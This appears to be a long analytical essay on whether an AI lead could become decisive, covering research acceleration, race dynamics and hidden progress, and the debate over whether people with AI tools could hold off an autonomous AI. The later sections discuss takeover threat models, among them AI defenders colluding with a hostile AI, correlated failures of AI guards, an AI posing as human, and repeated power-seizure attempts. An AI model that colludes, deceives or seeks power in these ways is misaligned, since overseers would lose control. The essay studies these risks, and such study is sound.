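Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models the same kind of feedback between two economic blocs. Let *X* be the gap in the quality of their AI and *Z* the gap in how widely they use it. Leaving aside shortages of hardware and any initial head start, the gaps change as follows:

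$$\frac{dX}{dt} = -aX + \beta Z \qquad\qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = \rho X - bZ$$

*a* and *b* are the rates at which the gaps would close on their own, *β* measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and *ρ* measures how much better AI increases use. When *a* and *b* are positive, the gaps grow if *βρ* is greater than *ab*. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2 a year. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the lead fades, since 0.01 is less than 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, the lead grows.

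Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a fuller model that included hardware, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The length of the head start made only a moderate difference. When investment responded quickly, a 3-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46% of simulations, and a 24-month head start did so in 62%.

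The assumptions largely produced this result. Each simulation used a random value for the technology gap's tendency to close or widen, drawn from a range in which about five eighths of the values make the gap widen by itself. By a rough count, nearly four fifths of the simulations with such a value produced a hundredfold gap. Only about one in twenty of the others did, nearly always because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. In Sytsma's model, therefore, revenue alone could make a lead compound, but it rarely produces extreme dominance within 20 years unless AI also speeds up AI research.

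### Is AI speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern". Its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second post under the same title, published in November, estimated that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving code for running finished models.

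An AI that finishes 46% of tasks would less than double the speed of research. If it did 46% of a researcher's work instantly and people did the rest as before, the whole job would take 54% as long, a speed-up of 1.85 times. Checking the AI's work and waiting for experiments would make the gain smaller. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining results from released and unreleased models, records of compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace and tentatively attributed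 80% of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. It rests mostly on tasks with clear right answers. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

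*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a more sceptical reading. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up about twofold once, rather than the industry speeding up fourfold, so Anthropic may simply have started using the same training method at scale a year later. If so, OpenAI's advantage passed to a rival before it could compound.

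METR's assessment made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). A twofold speed-up rules out the view that AI can hardly help without more compute. But researchers with unlimited AI assistants may still have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

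Other evidence comes from *pretraining loss*, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

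gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the jump to people. On this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and then applied two years of accumulated human research to a new model all at once. Such a backlog can be used only once, whereas a speed-up from AI could continue. The general capability indices did not jump as the loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to carry out tasks, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Lower loss may therefore have a delayed or limited effect on what a model can do.

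Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) covered an October report in which the company found no significant speed-up. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and it credited the strong results of its latest model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The October report is better evidence because it contained measurements, though things may have changed between the report and the interview.

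*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sharply shortens the group's earlier forecasts. It predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast adds little independent support because its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

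If AI speeds up research at every company, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. If AI speeds up only the leader's research, the lag in months grows too.

### What a six-week delay costs

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial", reasoning that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). However, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

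Research continues during the delay, so training can use better methods when it begins. Amodei was talking about Anthropic's position in a race and Lifland about when dangerous AI arrives, so both could be right. A six-week delay may let a rival take the lead even if it hardly affects when somebody builds a dangerous system.

The same model predicts a larger effect if developers wait before using each new system for research. If they waited 14 days every time, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These waits interrupt the loop in which AI improves AI, but the estimates depend on the assumed strength of that loop.

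### What works against dominance

Rivals learn from what a leader sells and even from what it announces. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's first reasoning model, which became much easier for others to reproduce after OpenAI published a graph showing that the model improved when it reasoned for longer. Anthropic required METR to remove most of its most informative evidence from the published assessment, to avoid helping other developers.

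Leaks may become rarer as AI takes over research, because fewer people will know the secrets. Copying also has to speed up with progress to keep rivals close. Suppose a follower can copy everything the leader discovers, but only after two months. Under the accelerating pattern, the follower is one-third as capable as the leader one month before *T*. A copying delay that keeps rivals close when capability doubles every six months could therefore leave them far behind when it doubles every few weeks.

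Physical work limits how quickly a lead in software becomes economic or military power. Sytsma uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. A developer three months ahead in software can't finish a factory before its rival catches up, unless its AI also makes construction far faster. But a chip shortage can also protect the leader if it already owns most of the chips.

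Followers that control something the leader needs, such as ASML's machines, can use it to bargain. They can also try to slow the leader down. Sytsma simulated a follower that restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its investment in hardware once the leader's income reaches five times its own. A strong version of this policy prevented 93% of the hundredfold gaps that came from use and reinvestment. It prevented only 12% when the AI itself made the technology gap grow, because by then the follower was acting on the effects of the leader's AI rather than their source.

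A rival that can't compete economically may threaten force. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions proposals in which the United States and China would threaten to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres to deter either from racing ahead. A government could also take control of a company that was becoming too powerful. Either approach works only if the government notices the growing lead in time.

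### How hidden progress enlarges a lead

Fudenberg and Koh study whether two firms could slow down by mutual agreement. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns

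$$e^{\alpha A - \beta B}$$

with *α* greater than *β*, so each gains from being ahead, but both also gain when they advance together. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, they can keep to an arrangement in which a leader not too far ahead of safety eventually slows down, lets the other catch up, and then moves forward with it at the speed of safety research. The leader gives up its lead because racing endangers its own profits.

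Secrecy weakens this arrangement. Suppose each firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly races at full speed while the other keeps to speed *g* will be (1 − *g*)*L* ahead before the other can respond. If *g* is one half, a six-month delay gives the racing firm a lead worth three months of work at full speed. The rival then starts racing too, but both move at the same speed, so the lead remains.

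The next table applies their formula to an example in which racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10% a year. Firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The risk of disaster does not depend on how far AI is ahead of safety.

| Risk of disaster per year | Longest hidden period that the agreement survives |
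|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any length |

At 5.5%, the agreement would hold if firms released each model three months after finishing it but fail if they waited six months. Delaying releases for safety reasons can therefore make an agreement harder to keep, unless inspectors can tell rivals about the unreleased models. METR's visit to Anthropic was this kind of inspection, but the parts Anthropic removed limit what a rival could learn from it.

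In the model, a firm's profit rises smoothly with its lead, which leaves out the important danger that a lead could let one firm disable its rival. If a few months of hidden development could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a rival that carried out its threat to start racing after discovering the deception would be too late.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Despite this extreme relative advantage, it did not dominate the world. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by supplying the city by air.

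Physical limits were part of the reason. According to figures it later declassified, the American government had only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Specialist teams needed days to assemble them, and bombers had to carry them through Soviet air defences. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe, so the American monopoly on the most powerful weapon did not extend to military power as a whole.

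The spread of technical knowledge then ended the American nuclear monopoly sooner than many Americans expected. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Soviet secrecy also hid how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb. American intelligence analysts had thought the first test would most likely come in mid-1953.

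The American government also chose not to use all the power it had. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the United States would eventually give up its bombs, but the Soviet Union refused. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether the United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened nuclear attack to stop every other country's nuclear programme. He suggests that moral scruples, fear of failure and internal disagreement keep human governments from such plans, and that a superintelligent AI with its own goals might not have the same restraints.

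Unlike atomic bombs, AI can help build its successor. The American lead in atomic bombs came from uranium, factories and people, all of which the Soviet Union could acquire with ordinary effort. If bombs had doubled the speed of bomb research every year, four years might have been enough to put the Soviet Union permanently behind. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about 5, yet the Soviet Union went on to build a large arsenal.

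## Could people with AI of their own hold off a more capable AI?

People still run the companies and countries that use AI to get ahead. But an AI might pursue its own goals against its developers' wishes, and many researchers worry that nobody could stop it if it were much cleverer than people. The sceptics' argument offers some hope, because people would have AI as well.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this case in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI that far surpasses people in many fields and has long-term goals. They then argue as follows:

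1. People will use AI tools in any conflict with such a system, for example to write code, find security flaws and advise on decisions.
2. These tools need only short-term goals. People can judge a finished program or bridge design on its merits, but they can't judge a ten-year plan for a company with confidence until they have tried it.
3. The fair comparison is therefore between people with short-term AI and an AI with long-term goals, not between people alone and AI.
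4. Both sides have similar help with engineering, hacking and science, so the autonomous AI's special advantage is in long-range planning.
5. Extra intelligence adds little to long-range planning because the world is so unpredictable.
6. The autonomous AI therefore has no insurmountable lead.

Barak and Edelman think this is more likely to be right than wrong, and don't claim to have proved it.

### How far ahead can anyone plan?

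Their analogy for the fifth step is weather forecasting. Elaborate computer models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but hardly at all over several months, because small errors grow. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Someone who measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately can forecast about 20 days further ahead, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

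Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of ruining it, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps but only 0.004% survive 1,000, so the AI rarely has a success to learn from. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, when trial and error had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used it to train agents that finish tasks lasting days. But a plan to take over the world would presumably take much longer.

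Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the weather comparison when replying to Barak and Edelman on the forum LessWrong. She argued that weather stays within a fixed range, but wealth and technology can keep growing, so an AI could plan to accumulate them without predicting events in detail. Barak answered that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such trends, and the rest is noise nobody can exploit.

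Another reader suggested that most long-range planning is short-term thinking applied to long-term questions. An AI can take a sensible step, see what happens and adjust, without foreseeing the whole year. This objection is a more serious problem for the essay, because the short-term skills that Barak and Edelman expect AI to have would then make it a good long-term planner too. But the same skills would make people's AI tools better advisers on strategy.

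### Two firms and the Swedish army's tests

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI at every level. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will raise the firm's market share. An AI chief executive might have a plan with no short explanation, as when a chess engine gives up its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply. The firm's board would have to trust the plan blindly for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such plans work outside games, so they expect the all-AI firm to have at most a small advantage.

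They support this with cognitive test scores of Swedish men, which Dal Bó and colleagues took from army entrance examinations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
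| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |

The chief executives scored lower than the doctors but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of intelligence were the key to leadership, firms that pay so much would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

The inference is weak because firms choose leaders for many qualities at once. Suppose ten unrelated qualities matter equally, including intelligence, and a firm picks the best of 1,000 candidates. On average, the person chosen will be only about one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence, close to the Swedish figure. Yet a more intelligent candidate with the same other qualities would do the job better. The data also cover only humans, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do.

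One LessWrong reader cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a study of the same Swedish data. It found that chief executives with higher scores ran larger companies and earned more, although the effect was modest. Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He added that even if a cleverer chief executive would do better, AI advisers might make up the difference.

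### Are people already near the limit in forecasting?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. They argue that trained people, especially in teams with simple automated tools, are already close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which a hostile AI might need to do. Their analysis excludes military AI.

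Forecasting tournaments test the first prediction. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals:

| Season | Bots' score (0 means equal) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
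| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to show that either side was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which often concern one-off events and require more judgement than extending a series of data. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later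 questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed fixed. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

AI has therefore roughly caught up with the best people, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The prediction would fail if AI kept improving and moved clearly ahead. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, puts the chance of that at about 70%. One reason is that Samotsvety, a team of unusually good forecasters, regularly beats ordinary superforecasters, who therefore can't be at the limit. Alexander's rough estimates are that the best possible AI would on average have given a 54% to 62% chance to events that a prediction market rated at 50% and that then happened.

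Even the lower figure could be valuable. Suppose a forecaster gives half of these evenly balanced events a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance, and they happen at those rates. The events that happened will have received an average forecast of 54% (0.64² + 0.36²). But the forecaster will win 64% of its even-money bets against the market, at least until other traders learn to copy it.

People can use the same forecasting tools as an autonomous AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that an AI system was less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets, but that combining the two gave better forecasts than the markets alone. The AI's forecasts evidently contained information that the market consensus lacked. If people keep access to tools this good, an autonomous AI that forecasts equally well has no forecasting advantage over them.

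### Would people's tools be good enough?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, agrees that it is fair to compare AI with people who have the best available tools. An AI artist would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of late 2022, who could use an image generator.

Grace names three advantages that an autonomous AI might keep. People might be unable to build an equivalent tool without creating another autonomous system. An AI that knows the final goal can shape every part of the work to suit that goal. It can also use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a separate tool. Grace compares this last advantage to doing mental arithmetic instead of using a calculator, which helps when shopping for groceries but hardly matters when choosing a mortgage. The autonomous AI's lead might therefore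 be smallest on large, slow projects such as scientific research.

A reader of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* on the Alignment Forum thought the second and third advantages could be large. ChatGPT often failed to do what its users wanted, but an AI with the same abilities built in might not have that trouble. Barak and Edelman hoped that people could extract useful short-term tools from a long-term AI, but Edelman later agreed that this would probably be extremely hard.

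If the autonomous AI is a developer's newest unreleased model, people outside the company may have only tools from several months earlier. This delay would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. But people would still control most of the world's computers at first, so they might make up for somewhat weaker tools by running more of them. In Hex, for example, a model with less training could match a stronger one by using more compute during play.

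### Would the tools stay on people's side?

The argument also depends on people's AI systems working against the hostile AI. A LessWrong commenter thought they might join it instead. If the usual way of training AI produces systems with harmful long-term goals, the systems defending people could have such goals too, and might achieve more of them by helping the hostile AI.

Edelman replied that this would have to happen extremely consistently, because even some reliable systems would give people a defence. The commenter agreed that inconsistency would help a lot but doubted it would remove the danger, because people might not be able to tell which systems were reliable. The commenter still thought an AI takeover was unlikely, putting the chance at 10–20%.

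AI systems could also fail together without hostile intent. Suppose two AI guards each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if they are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, the second guard adds nothing and 10% get through. An attacker that has the model can also practise on it until an attack works, then use that attack against everyone who relies on the model. Using guards from different developers should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because developers often train their models on the answers of other developers' models and may copy some of their faults.

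Shared faults can also help people. Barak mentioned research in which simple but unusual strategies beat professional-strength Go programs, although another commenter doubted one of the studies. If a hostile AI had a similar weakness, people with a copy of its model could safely search the copy for it.

### Can people use their tools fast enough?

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, could perhaps read 1,000 pages of company reports in a day. In one of the LessWrong replies, a commenter estimated that an AI running Amazon could take in about 30 million times as much, including the record of what each customer clicked on. It might notice patterns that never reach a human manager's summary.

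AI tools could find and report these patterns, but the commenter thought that most of the information would never reach a person making the final decisions. The firm could let the tools decide instead, but then, in the commenter's view, it would in effect have built the autonomous AI it was competing against.

Barak and Edelman doubt that having far more information would greatly improve a chief executive's decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is irrelevant to most work. In the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people supervise the whole. This works when engineers know in advance which fast decisions the system will face, but a hostile AI could look for one they hadn't expected.

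Chess shows how little a person may eventually add to an AI's play. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and engines regularly beat engines playing alone. Narayanan and Kapoor say the human on such a team can now hardly do better than accept the engine's moves.

People may still prefer a slower firm that they trust. Barak expects that people would put an AI in charge only if it were far better than a human leader. Kosoy replied that an AI could avoid this problem by pretending to be human or by paying someone to act as its public face.

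### A small edge used many times

An autonomous AI may not need an overwhelming advantage if it can use a small one often enough. For example, a competitor with 10% more compute would be a strong favourite to win a long series of Hex games, and ordinary business could give an AI thousands of chances to use a small advantage. Grace expects that AI systems only mildly better than people with tools might still outcompete them, but slowly, giving people more time to respond, for instance by subsidising human work.

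Economic pressure could also lead people to give up their safer tools. Another reader on the Alignment Forum imagined that long-term AI had an advantage equivalent to only 50% more compute. At the exponent measured for Hex, a player with that advantage would win about 62% of games. Most firms might adopt long-term AI for such an advantage unless regulators or customers objected.

An attempt to seize power is different from a series of business deals, because people may shut the AI down if they catch it. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of giving it permanent control and a 10% chance of getting it shut down, and otherwise it can try again. Its chance of eventually succeeding is

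$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.10} \approx 9\%$$

A slightly better planner, with a 2% chance of success per attempt, would succeed 17% of the time. People can therefore hold off a more capable AI if they detect most attempts before one succeeds. But if ten such systems tried independently, each with a 1% chance per attempt, there would be a 61% chance that at least one succeeded.

### Chess with a material handicap

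People would begin a conflict with AI owning nearly all the money, factories and weapons. Chess gives a rough idea of how far such resources can offset weaker play, because a stronger player can start without some of its pieces. If an engine were 800 Elo points stronger than a grandmaster, the grandmaster would expect to score only about 1% in ordinary games. Matches with a handicap have been much closer:

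| Match | Engine's handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka against Jaan Ehlvest, 2007 | One pawn | Engine won 5.5–2.5 |
| Rybka against Roman Dzindzichashvili, 2008 | One pawn, and the human always moved first | Drawn 4–4 |
| Komodo against David Smerdon, 2020 | One knight, worth about three pawns | Human won 5–1 |

These matches involved different players and engines, so they show only the general pattern. The handicap people need has grown as engines have improved. Alexander, who claims no knowledge of chess, writes that one pawn was enough for the best humans when computers first overtook them in the late 1990s, and that they now need about 2.4. Time matters too. Versions of Leela trained for handicap games have started without a knight and still beaten grandmasters in fast games, where people have little time to use their extra piece.

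Grace's evidence from ordinary life also suggests that resources can outweigh intelligence. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, far less than the difference inherited wealth can make. But a very advanced AI might differ from all of these people much more than they differ from one another.

In one respect, people's chances are better than the handicap matches suggest, because the grandmasters played without an engine. People with slightly weaker AI and far more resources would be more like the favoured side in a lopsided TCEC opening, which beats even a somewhat better engine if its starting advantage is large enough.

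In other respects, chess makes people look safer than they would be. A chess engine can't buy back its missing knight or recruit its opponent's pieces, but an AI could spend years acquiring resources and human allies before any open conflict. Chess players also see the whole board and know that a game has begun, while people might not realise they were in a contest until they had lost much of their advantage.
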